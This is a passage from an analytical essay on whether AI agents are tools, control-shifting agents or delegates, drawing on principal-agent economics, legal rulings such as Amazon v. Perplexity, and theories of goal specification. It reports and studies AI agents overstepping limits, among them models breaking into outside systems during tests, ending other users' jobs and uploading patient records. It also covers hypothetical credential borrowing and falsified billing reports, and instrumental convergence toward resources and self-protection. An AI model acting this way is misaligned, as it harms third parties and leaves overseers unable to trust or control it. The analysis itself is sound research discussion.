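- Long-term planning is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

This handles some of the cases that the levels get wrong. The deletion script has a very direct impact, but its author specified exactly what it does and it plans nothing, so, like a thermostat, it isn't very agentic. The script is dangerous for other reasons. The cloud-bill agent rates high on all four, and having it ask for approval would lower its directness of impact without changing the other three. Chan and colleagues say that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact. They give the example of factory robots, which run for long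 periods without an operator but only do the intended thing to the intended product. They call these robots autonomous but deny that they have agency.

Their main example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, decides which papers to read, follows up the references and writes the review. A more agentic system would take the topic and do the rest. Its user, they say, would neither need nor be able to specify which papers were relevant. This illustrates the control-shift view, because the user saves a week's work by giving up the choice of what counts as relevant, and may not notice that there was a choice. This is true only of some designs, however. A system could show its list of papers and ask for corrections before writing, though a user in a hurry could ignore the list.

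Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers have full control over how their systems behave. They insist that using it does not shift responsibility from people to machines. They also answer a complaint that Margaryan would make two years later, that talk of machine agency takes agency away from people. In their view, the danger lies in refusing to use the word, because people who think an AI system cannot have agency will not recognize when they are giving up their own.

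They expected companies to deploy more agentic systems even where the technology wasn't ready, because the pressure to deploy would lead companies to overcome or ignore its limitations. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed agentic systems, used their four characteristics as a working description of which systems to include. Only 19.4% of the systems it listed had a published formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% had reports of outside safety evaluations. These figures measure disclosure, and a company may do safety work that it doesn't publish. Still, they fit the forecast fairly well, and they mean that users usually had little information for judging how far to trust one of these agents.

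*Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by Joyce Chai and Peter Railton of the University of Michigan (updated July 2026), explains why the loss of control is hard to avoid. It describes agency as a profile of seven capacities. The first six are representing one's surroundings, having goals, forming expectations about what actions are worth, choosing between actions, planning and monitoring oneself, and learning when results differ from expectations. The seventh, autonomy, is the ability to do all this more or less without outside control. Robotic vacuum cleaners have a little of most of these capacities.

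On this account, people want agents because they often can't specify in advance everything a job will require. They give the system a goal and some constraints, and the system works out the means. Chai and Railton say that this kind of autonomy reduces human control or oversight. This is the best argument for the control-shift view, because it ties the loss of control to what makes an agent useful, which is that the user doesn't have to make every decision. If the head of the company had known which database was idle and when the reporting program ran, there would have been little reason to use an agent.

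The argument supports only a limited conclusion, because Chai and Railton say that people still set the end goals of most AI systems, and that the systems' freedom covers subgoals and plans. The tool view's taxi reply therefore holds as long as choosing subgoals stays clearly separate from choosing goals. They also say that the greatest threat for now may come from how people design, train, use and misuse agents.

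Users can also become less able to exercise control. Chai and Railton imagine a person whose assistant is at least as competent as they are at everyday tasks, and who gradually loses the skills, and then the confidence, to question what it does. They cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) in which using AI made people less confident in their own beliefs. Participants deferred to the AI even when they already had evidence against it. A user like this can still stop the assistant, but is less likely to see a reason to.

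Chai and Railton agree with Mitchell and colleagues that autonomy reduces human control, but they disagree about what to do. Mitchell and colleagues would limit the autonomy, while Chai and Railton would accept much of it and try to make the agent trustworthy. Chai and Railton don't want agents wholly under their users' control, because some users are malicious and others are mistaken. They compare agents to children, who become safe to leave alone by learning to regulate themselves and are sometimes right to refuse an adult's demand. They want developers to train agents in widely shared ethical principles, so that part of "control" becomes the agent's self-control. They admit that this is risky, since people evolved to be social and AI agents did not.

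The best-known version of this view is Yuval Harari's, and Margaryan was responding to it. Harari repeated it at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said AI "is not just another tool. It is an agent." He said that a person decides whether to use a knife for salad or for murder, whereas AI is a knife that can decide for itself.

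Harari's knife comparison leaves out the user's instruction. Unlike a knife, an agent can be told to cut the cloud bill by 20%, and an agent with that instruction isn't choosing freely between cutting salad and committing murder. His comparison to mercenaries comes closer. In a story he described as part myth and part history, a king of the Britons hires Anglo-Saxons to fight the Picts and the Scots. They win, notice that the country is rich and its people weak, and take it over. The mercenaries achieved their assigned goal, but they took the country because they wanted it for themselves. Harari has to assume something similar about AI, and he told the audience that AI agents can acquire a will to survive. The control-shift view doesn't depend on that assumption. A mercenary with no ambitions of his own who burns down the king's villages because that is the quickest way to win has also taken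 control of how the war is fought away from the king.

Harari also described a way people could lose control whatever the machines' goals. He imagined AI systems building a financial system too complicated for any person to understand. He compared people in that position to horses, which can see that someone is trading them for shiny coins but don't understand money. People would keep their formal authority over finance without knowing what they were deciding. In *AI is not a Tool*, van Biezen (2025) argues on philosophical grounds for a milder conclusion, that the assumption of a "dumb tool" no longer holds because people increasingly hand decisions to machines. Neither offers data on how often this leaves anyone unable to take a decision back.

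### The competitive argument

If autonomy takes control from users, they could instead buy systems that only advise, as Karnofsky hoped. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they won't. The essay holds that systems that act will outcompete tools, in Karnofsky's sense of the word, because they will be worth more to their owners and more intelligent. An OpenAI employee known online as roon restated the argument in July 2026.

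The economic half of the argument starts from Amdahl's law, a computer engineering rule about how much a process gains when one part of it speeds up. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a job takes, improving the machine's part can make the whole job at most 1/*h* times as fast. Branwen's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. Improving the program can therefore make the firm trade at most twice as fast as it does now.

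As models improve, human approval therefore takes up a larger share of the time a job takes. Suppose the cloud-bill agent needs an hour for its own work and the user spends another hour approving its steps, so approval doubles the time. If a new model does the same work in six minutes, the job takes 66 minutes with approval and six without, so approval makes it eleven times as long. The user is no slower than before, but has a stronger incentive to let the agent work without approval.

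People may also stop being useful for checking an agent's work. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, as Branwen tells it, teams were increasingly winning because the opposing team's human had made a mistake, sometimes just a slip of the mouse. The human contribution shrank to preparing openings. Branwen also thinks that buyers want results and accept advice only as a substitute. In response to Karnofsky's Google Maps example, Branwen says that people want to be at their destination without having driven, rather than to have good directions.

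The other half of the argument is about intelligence. Branwen offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. The agent can always choose to only communicate, as a tool does, and it can do better where acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The more interesting reason agents can do better is that acting produces information. A data set of random robot-arm movements might not contain a single successful grip, so a system that only studied the data would never learn to grip anything. A system that could try a movement, see the result and try again would learn. AlphaGo first learned Go by predicting human players' moves, and it became better than any human only after it played against itself.

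This half of Branwen's argument gives developers a strong reason to train systems as agents, but it gives users a weaker reason to let those systems act on their own. Many of the actions Branwen lists take place inside the system or during its training, such as choosing which examples to learn from or how long to work on a hard problem. AlphaGo's games against itself affected nobody. A developer could train a model by letting it act in simulations and then sell it as an adviser, and the model would keep most of what it had learned.

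The essay has done well as a forecast of what people would buy, at least in software. Chai and Railton count coding agents among the most commercially mature kinds of agent, and Stein's download figures show use shifting toward functions that change things. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives the same explanation as Branwen, that AI companies are making their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Robots are much further behind. Branwen allows that regulation or the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places. Mitchell and colleagues report some restraint of this kind at the start of 2025, when technology companies were holding back agents that could make purchases on their own, because an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. Branwen also points readers to Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019),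 which argues that narrow tools will win economically.

But commercial success doesn't show that users have lost control. People also prefer washing machines to washboards, and nobody thinks the machine has taken over the laundry. The argument also has to show that the features buyers pay for are the same ones that remove control. Amdahl's law supports this only for controls that make the agent wait for a person. A spending cap adds no time during the run, nor does an account without permission to delete databases, and a backup adds only a little. Competition gives companies a reason to drop step-by-step approval, which Narayanan and Kapoor also expect to fail, but much less reason to drop limits set in advance.

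The user's ability to stop a run is harder to protect in this way, because it depends on a person noticing in time. Branwen mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system went wrong in 2012. High-speed trading firms can't keep many people in the loop, so losses can mount before anyone has worked out what the problem is. Knight had written the software, which was conventional code, and it owned the machines and was entitled to switch them off at any moment. It still lost control of them because they were faster than its staff. With an agent, a language model decides what to do next, so people also have no script to consult. Limits set in advance help with both problems, but only against the kinds of damage that someone anticipated.

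## The case that an agent is a delegate, and how the law treats it

Employers can't anticipate everything their staff will do either. They limit what an employee may sign or spend, check some of the work, and accept that the firm will usually pay for mistakes. The delegate view treats a user-directed agent in much the same way. Somebody gave the agent its power to act, as the head of the company did by giving the cloud-bill agent access to the account. So the useful questions are what that person delegated, how the work is supervised, and who answers for the result.

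The delegate view is compatible with the tool view's claim that the goal is the user's and the control-shift view's claim that the agent makes many of the decisions, since most employees also work toward someone else's goal and make many of the decisions themselves.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists call a person who wants something done the principal, and the person who does it for them the agent (here "delegate", to avoid confusion with AI agents). The principal-agent problem arises when the delegate has different aims from the principal and knows things the principal doesn't, and the principal can't easily watch the delegate. Suppose a shop's sales fall while its owner is away. The owner can't tell whether the manager was lazy or fewer people walked past. There would be little problem if the manager cared about sales as much as the owner does, or if the owner could easily watch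 the manager.

The textbook remedy is to tie pay to results. The owner pays a wage *w* = *a* + *bx*, where *x* is sales, *a* is a fixed salary and *b* is the manager's share. A larger *b* gives the manager more reason to work but also more exposure to bad luck, so a cautious manager will want a larger *a*. No contract removes the problem entirely. Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) divides the cost of delegation into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the delegate spends on giving assurances, and the loss that remains because the delegate still decides some things differently from the principal.

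All the causes of the problem also apply to the cloud-bill agent. Its aims can differ from the user's because training may have rewarded reports that look finished, and because the user's one-sentence request left so much out. The model also processes far more usage data than the user will ever read. Monitoring is easier in one respect, because the scaffold can record every request, which no employer could do with an accountant, though someone still has to read the record.

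The remedies carry over much less well. An agent has no use for a share of the savings, no career to protect, and no assets a court could take. A contractor can give assurance by buying insurance or leaving a deposit, but only the people and companies around an agent can do that. Incentives therefore have to target the developer, the user, or a business in between.

A company can run some checks on software that would be impossible with staff. It can repeat the same job a thousand times in a sealed copy of its cloud account before trusting the agent with the real one. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, points out that people can copy, reset and redeploy agents with few social consequences. However, the copies share their weaknesses. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will both miss only 1%, but if the second is a copy that misses whatever the first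 missed, the figure is still 10%.

Liu tested how far the comparison with human organizations holds when several agents work together. Liu simulated 8,000 office-type tasks under seven ways of organizing agents, and also ran real language models on jobs such as software repair and legal review. Arrangements that imitated human teams often did worse when they added handoffs that lost information, debates between agents that made the same mistakes, or extra checking. Agents did better when they worked from a shared record that people could inspect. Liu presents the results as evidence about mechanisms, not as an estimate of how agents perform in general. The results suggest that a manager's experience is more useful for anticipating what can go wrong with agents than for deciding how to organize them.

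### Five roles for the user

The designer of an agent partly decides how closely a user supervises it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, describes five levels, each named after the user's role. The paper keeps the model, its functions and its computer the same at every level and changes only what the user does. Its example is a request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

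| User's role | How the work goes | What the user can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports on request | Direct everything, since the agent acts only when the user asks or approves |
| Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads reports while the user analyzes data | Take over any part of the agent's work at any time |
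| Consultant | The agent plans and works for long stretches, and asks which topics to explore and whether its references are reliable | Comment, pause the work and ask for changes, but perhaps not take over |
| Approver | The agent does the work and turns to the user when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approve or refuse, and supply things such as passwords |
| Observer | The agent does the work and deals with obstacles by itself | Read the log and use an emergency off switch |

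The cloud-bill run was close to the observer level, because the user saw nothing until the last message. The same model could have done the job with the user as a consultant. It might then have asked the head of the company whether a slower website was acceptable, rather than which size of database machine to use, which they probably couldn't have answered. Feng and colleagues regard choosing what to ask, and when, as one of the main open problems at the consultant level.

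Their central claim is that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator but does so all day in the background has little agency and a lot of autonomy. Developers can therefore adjust both what an agent can access and how often it has to ask its user.

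This is right about what developers can do, but it is a weaker guide to what they will do because, as Branwen argues, competition gives them a reason to choose the lower rows of the table. Capability also limits the choice to some extent, since an agent that loses track after ten steps can't do useful work for an observer. The levels describe the role a developer designed for the user, but the user may not fill it. For example, an approver who doesn't understand a request isn't really supervising the agent.

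Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates". An outside body would certify how an agent behaves, so that before connecting it to their own agents, other developers could assess its risks and know whether it stops to ask its user. A firm does something similar when it tells its bank which employees may sign checks. But if autonomy is a setting, which is their central claim, a certificate covers an agent only while that setting stays unchanged, and anyone who runs open weights with their own scaffold can change the setting.

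### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for the harm they do. We normally hold people responsible for a machine, he said, only if they know enough about how it will behave and have enough influence over it. A learning machine's behavior depends on experience that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can foresee, so neither meets this condition.

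The cloud-bill case fits Matthias's argument fairly well, because nobody at the developer had heard of the company's reporting program, and the head of the company may not have known that the idle database existed. It fits less well because Matthias was concerned with machines that keep learning in use, and the model's weights don't change during the run. The developer can therefore test exactly the model that customers will get, though not in every customer's account.

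The usual reply is that someone always chose to deploy the machine. Deborah Johnson (2015) argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on human choices, not on how complex the technology is. People can also be responsible for taking a risk without having foreseen the particular harm, as when someone lets an untested agent delete files in a live account without knowing which ones it will delete.

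I think this reply works better for compensation than for blame. Suppose the user bought an agent with a good safety record, followed all the advice that came with it, and still lost a customer's records. It may be fair to make the user or the developer pay, but it is hard to say that either did anything wrong. Blame can also be hard to assign when several people were involved. The developer, the scaffold's writer, the business that sold the product and the user may each have made a small, reasonable decision. The law can deal with both difficulties by settling in advance who pays.

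### What different laws would do with the same run

Suppose the cloud-bill agent reaches its 20% target by committing the company to a three-year contract for discounted servers, and then deletes a backup that holds a customer's records.

The contract probably binds the company. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which programs can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions. The act calls such a program an "electronic agent", but its official commentary describes it as a tool of the person who uses it. The drafters foresaw that programs might act autonomously, not just automatically, and they left courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

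A 2024 United Nations model law on automated contracting likewise attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it. Countries can adopt an optional exception, under which the other side can't rely on an action that it knew, or should have known, the user couldn't reasonably have expected. That exception might protect the company if its agent had ordered a thousand times its usual number of servers, but a three-year discount is an ordinary purchase.

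Under agency law, which governs people who act for others, if an employee rather than software had signed the contract without permission, the company could usually escape it unless it had given the cloud provider reason to think the employee had authority. This law doesn't apply directly to software, because an agency relationship requires both sides to consent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, says that a computer program can be neither principal nor agent, and that a user bears the consequences of its malfunctions as with any other instrument. A company can therefore be bound by a contract its software signed, even when it could have escaped the same contract signed by an employee.

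Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The airline suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay.

The deleted records raise different issues because the customer had no contract with the agent or its developer. The customer could sue the company for negligence, and the claim would depend on whether the company had taken reasonable care. Giving an agent permission to delete backups when the job didn't require it would suggest that it hadn't. A product liability claim would instead be against the manufacturer, and would depend on whether the product was defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.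 A 2024 European Union directive classes software as a product, and member states are due to apply the new rules to products sold from December 9, 2026. But the directive compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so the company couldn't use it to recover its own losses.

All these rules apply regardless of what the agent intended. But fraud and many crimes depend on a state of mind, so a business could in principle escape liability by giving a job to software that has none. To address this, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) propose in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that courts judge AI by objective standards. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonably foreseeable results of what it does, or ask whether the people who designed and deployed it took reasonable care to reduce the risk. In their view, using an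 AI agent in place of a person should not lower anyone's duty of care.

Their proposal makes the principal responsible for the work, which is the most useful part of the delegate view, without assuming that the delegate has a mind. Courts could adopt it more easily for civil claims than for crimes, because they are reluctant to convict people under a broad reading of a statute. That reluctance affected the first major American ruling on an AI agent's access to a website.

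### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet. Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's password-protected account. Amazon told Perplexity both before and after the launch that it would not allow this. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the core of the dispute was Perplexity's decision not to send a "user-agent string", a short label that would have identified the agent to Amazon and allowed Amazon to block it.

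Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), Perplexity compared the Assistant to browser features that fill in a customer's address, and Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers were sending the Assistant instructions for navigating the store, so its actions were Perplexity's. In effect, Perplexity argued that the Assistant was the customer's tool, while Amazon treated it more like a delegate that Perplexity had sent.

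On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. Her order, quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*, found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), supported her. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let a platform revoke a third party's access even though users had agreed to share their access. In the same way, a bank can turn away a customer's nephew even if the customer gave him the key to a deposit box.

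The Ninth Circuit paused the order about a week later and then heard Perplexity's appeal. According to a Reuters report reposted by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user could be seen as giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. Another judge, John Hinderaker, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On August 4 the court ruled for Perplexity and canceled the order. It reasoned that "access" means entering a computer system and that "whoever" means a person. The Assistant therefore couldn't access anything in the statute's sense, because it was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's computer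 communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in favor of the accused. If Perplexity's access was a crime, its customers might also be guilty for helping, and the court doubted that Congress had intended that.

On the evidence so far, a shopping agent with the user's permission counts as the user under these two laws. By "tool" the court meant that the Assistant isn't a legal person. People who hold the delegate view can accept that, so the ruling isn't a general victory for the tool view. The result then depended on the route the messages took. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) advises developers that an agent that contacts a store's servers directly, without going through the user's device, might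 get a different result. Both kinds of agent could make the same choices about what to buy, so the distinction has little to do with who controls the purchase.

The court also left open what would happen if a developer had more control over its agent. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), greater autonomy might change the result as well. More control would make the developer look like the one entering, but the effect of greater autonomy isn't obvious. If neither the user nor the developer directed the entry, the court's reading of "whoever" would prevent it from naming the agent instead. The court would then have to stretch the idea of access to reach one of the companies or people involved, or find that nobody had accessed the computer, which would create Matthias's responsibility gap in a statute.

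The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, compares two older cases. In one, the court held that customers of a service that recorded television programs on a company's machines made the copies themselves, because they pressed the button. In the other, Ticketmaster won against a company that supplied ticket-buying software to brokers and apparently went on helping them use it. Goldman suggests that a supplier may become the legally relevant actor if it helps enough, but nobody yet knows how much help that takes. He also asks what happens to the users if Perplexity is not liable.

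A footnote to the ruling says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. We would expect this if an agent is a delegate, because a representative can't have more authority than the person they represent. If a customer's contract with Amazon forbids unidentified agents, the customer has no permission to pass on to one.

Amazon asked for a rehearing in August, warning of agents' "rogue actions", according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). A software industry association supported Amazon and argued that the judges had failed to credit evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant. The court denied the request on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). In its August ruling, the court had decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on its hacking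 claims, so the case went back to the trial court.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. On September 21 it filed an amended complaint that also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It had begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, the evening before, with a notice that unauthorized agents violate conditions its customers have accepted. An Amazon spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use those details without seeing them. A business might raise the same points about a human representative, who would have to say who they were and whether they had the customer's login details.

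### Does the delegate view treat software as a person?

Margaryan's complaint that words like "agent" and "collaborator" put machines on the same level as people applies even more clearly to "employee" and "representative". The worry is realistic. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, and critics replied that this would help manufacturers avoid responsibility. Air Canada's defense shows how a company might try to avoid responsibility in this way.

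But people delegate work to things that aren't persons. A farmer who sends a dog to bring in the sheep chooses its job, trains it, supervises it and pays if it kills a neighbor's hens. The dog earns no wages and nobody can sue it. The farmer can ask all the delegate view's questions about the dog without treating it as an employee, and would learn little by insisting that it was equipment, like a fence.

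The comparison with employees is more dangerous when it gives users an employer's excuses. An employer generally pays for harm an employee does in the course of the job, but may not have to if the employee was pursuing their own ends. This is tolerable because the injured person can still sue the employee. If a user could avoid liability by saying that the cloud-bill agent had exceeded its authority, the customer with the missing records could perhaps sue the developer, but nobody else. Limits on an agent's authority are a good way to restrain it, but they shouldn't excuse the person who set it running. Ayres and Balkin's rule about the duty of care would prevent users from relying on that excuse.

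Liu rejects the view of agents as neutral tools and the view of them as a human team. An agent assigned to review legal work does so because its instructions and permissions call for it, and it has no profession to be loyal to. The lawyers who use it remain accountable for the advice. This affects how people delegate as well as who is liable. An accountant told to cut the cloud bill by 20% would probably hesitate before deleting a customer's records, because accountants know about audits, lawsuits and losing their jobs. A manager can give the accountant a one-sentence instruction because the accountant already has that caution. An agent's training may supply some of it, but the user can't count on that and has to put the important limits into the agent's permissions.

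## Whether choosing subgoals amounts to choosing goals

Careful permissions still leave an agent with many decisions, and some of them affect what the user turns out to have asked for. This is a problem for people who call an agent a tool because its goal comes from outside it. Their taxi comparison works only if the agent's choice of route leaves the destination alone. An agent told to cut the cloud bill by 20% may do any of these things along the way:

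- It can pick a means, such as switching off idle machines.
- It can make a vague goal precise, for example by deciding which backups count as unneeded.
- It can obtain means that nobody granted it, such as a colleague's credentials for servers that its own account can't change.
- It can replace the goal, for example by altering the billing report so that the total looks 20% lower.

Switching off idle machines is like the taxi's choice of route, because the goal is still the user's. An agent that alters the report is no longer pursuing the user's goal, since the company still pays as much as before. Deciding about the backups and borrowing the credentials are harder to classify, for different reasons.

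### Means, ends and specifications

On a simple view of practical reasoning, a person starts with an end and reasons only about how to reach it. Aristotle seems to endorse this view in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he says that we deliberate about what contributes to ends and not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for instance, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. If this view were right, an agent could reason for hours without affecting the goal, because all its reasoning would be about means.

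David Wiggins argued in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1976) that the picture misreads Aristotle and leaves out much of what people deliberate about. The Greek phrase often translated as "means" covers whatever is "toward the end", including things that would count as achieving the end as well as things that would cause it. Somebody who wants an interesting holiday will find it harder to work out what would be interesting for them, given their time and money, than to find out how to buy a ticket. Wiggins described this as a search for the best specification of the end, and held that the person cannot look for means until they have one.

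The request to cut the cloud bill by 20% is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the company usually pays $40,000 a month but paid $50,000 last month because of a one-off data transfer. A 20% cut from last month's bill would bring it to $40,000, which the company will reach next month if the agent does nothing. A 20% cut from the usual bill would bring it to $32,000, and the agent may have to delete backups to get there. Both readings are reasonable. The agent has to choose one before it can look for savings, and its choice determines much of what the user gets.

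Chai and Railton, in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use the example of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that found entirely new moves in chess and Go. AlphaZero had far more freedom over its moves than most agents have in a cloud account, but it was free to choose only the means, because the rules of chess define winning exactly. Few of the jobs people give to agents have such an exact definition of success.

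Henry Richardson developed Wiggins's idea in *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990) and *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Roughly, one goal specifies another if everything that would satisfy the narrower goal would also satisfy the original, and the narrower goal adds relevant detail, such as when, how or for whom. "Get the bill down to $32,000 and keep every customer's records" specifies the 20% cut by this test. "Make the report show $32,000" does not, because the report can show $32,000 while the company still pays $40,000.

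The subset condition distinguishes making a goal precise from replacing it, but it allows some terrible specifications. For example, shutting down the company's website would cut the bill by well over 20%, though the head of the company presumably wants to stay in business. Richardson therefore also requires a specification to fit with the person's other ends. An agent knows only some of those ends and has to guess the rest.

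Wiggins and Richardson were writing about people who work out their own ends, whereas the agent works out someone else's. An agent that decides which backups are unneeded has chosen part of the end, so it supplies more than the means to the user's goal. But that doesn't make the goal the agent's. Architects often make their clients' vague wishes precise, and the clients usually still recognize the house as the one they wanted. A sensible test is whether the user, on learning of the choice, would accept it as a reading of their request. The head of the company might accept either baseline month, but would almost certainly not accept the deletion of a backup that held a customer's records.

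This test is weakest where the user had no opinion beforehand. Someone who has never thought about how slow a website can acceptably be will probably accept whatever the agent decided, so their acceptance is poor evidence that the decision was theirs. The agent can reduce the problem by asking, as it would if the user were a consultant in Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scheme. But if it asks about everything, the user may as well do the job themselves.

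Letting agents revise their reading of a goal also has a practical benefit. Chai and Railton point out that agency as such doesn't require goals to come from outside, since people and animals form and change their end goals as well as their plans. They think this makes agents more flexible, because an agent with more of its responses wired in adapts less well to new circumstances. If the cloud-bill agent finds halfway through that the company is about to launch a product, it should reconsider which machines count as idle. A more capable agent would notice more such reasons and would probably reinterpret its instructions more often.

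### Means that nobody granted

Borrowing a colleague's credentials passes Richardson's subset condition, because it does lower the bill. The agent is still working toward the user's goal, only without permission. It is more useful to keep limits separate from goals than to treat the user's goal as "a 20% cut using only the access I gave", which would make borrowing credentials fail the condition. If an agent oversteps to serve its user, the user can still mostly believe its report of the savings, but should check how it got them. If it has replaced the user's goal, the user has reason to doubt the report as well.

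A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is a fairly clear case of an AI model pursuing an assigned goal by means it was not authorized to use. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations.

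Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. An agent in that position can stay within its limits as it understands them and still break into somebody's computer. It may keep to both the user's goal and the user's stated limits while the victim suffers the same damage.

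Having access is also different from having permission. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, describes an incident much like the cloud-bill example. A researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation job that had stopped producing useful results. The model ended every user's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic calls this "reckless" but doesn't mean the word to describe the model's internal reasoning. The account doesn't mention borrowed credentials. The model made the request much broader than the researcher intended, and the scaffold carried it out.

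In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) look for similar behavior where nobody has asked for anything harmful and all the software works. In one scenario, an agent summarizes patient records for an overwhelmed hospital while a nurse and a doctor wait for the next summary. The agent has a function for uploading files to an outside service, and the risky response is to send the records there because it would be faster. Across 21 agents, they found that misaligned behavior was common, and more likely when the scenario contained more realistic context. Safety instructions and guardrails gave unstable or limited protection. Language models wrote the scenarios and judged the responses, although people checked the judgments. The scenarios also gave agents the harmful function, so the results are better evidence of what agents do when a harmful option is available than of how often one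 is available.

In ordinary use, serious cases seem to be rare. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including records of training and many kinds of tests, and found the four incidents again but no others as severe. It first filtered the transcripts for signs of internet access, so the search would have missed an agent using a colleague's credentials inside one company. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 overstepped in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and that it did so to finish the user's task "rather than pursuing any independent goal". A completion is one reply from the model, and a long run can contain hundreds. If every run had 300, up to 3% of runs could contain an overstep.

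### Instrumental convergence

Some people expect agents to seek means they weren't given, whatever their goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals unchanged unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. His example was a robot built only to play chess, which might break into other machines because more computing power would help it win. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom called this instrumental convergence and argued that some subgoals, such as acquiring resources, would help with so many final goals that a capable agent is likely to pursue them whatever its own goal is.

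Let *p* be the probability that an agent reaches its goal with what it has, and *q* the probability if it first obtains an extra resource. If *q* is greater than *p*, and the agent aims only to reach the goal, it will get the resource. The argument doesn't depend on what the goal is, so it applies equally to winning at chess, curing a disease or lowering a bill.

A bounded task, such as cutting a cloud bill by 20%, does not by itself limit the effort an agent puts into it, so the agent may still have a use for more resources once the bill is low enough. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes an agent told to make exactly a million paperclips. It could go on acquiring resources to recount them, since it can never be completely certain that it has made the right number. A stopping rule can limit an agent's effort. If the cloud-bill agent stops once it is 95% sure of the saving, it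 gains nothing from a resource that would make it 99% sure. Today's agents stop when the model judges that the job is done, which is an informal rule of this sort.

The length of the task also matters. Extra servers help an agent only if it has time to use them, and a run that ends this afternoon leaves little time. Instrumental convergence is therefore a reason to expect the cloud-bill agent to try to get whatever access would help today, but very little reason to expect it to accumulate power for later or protect itself after its last message. If the instruction were to "keep our cloud bill low", with no end date, much of the original argument would apply again.

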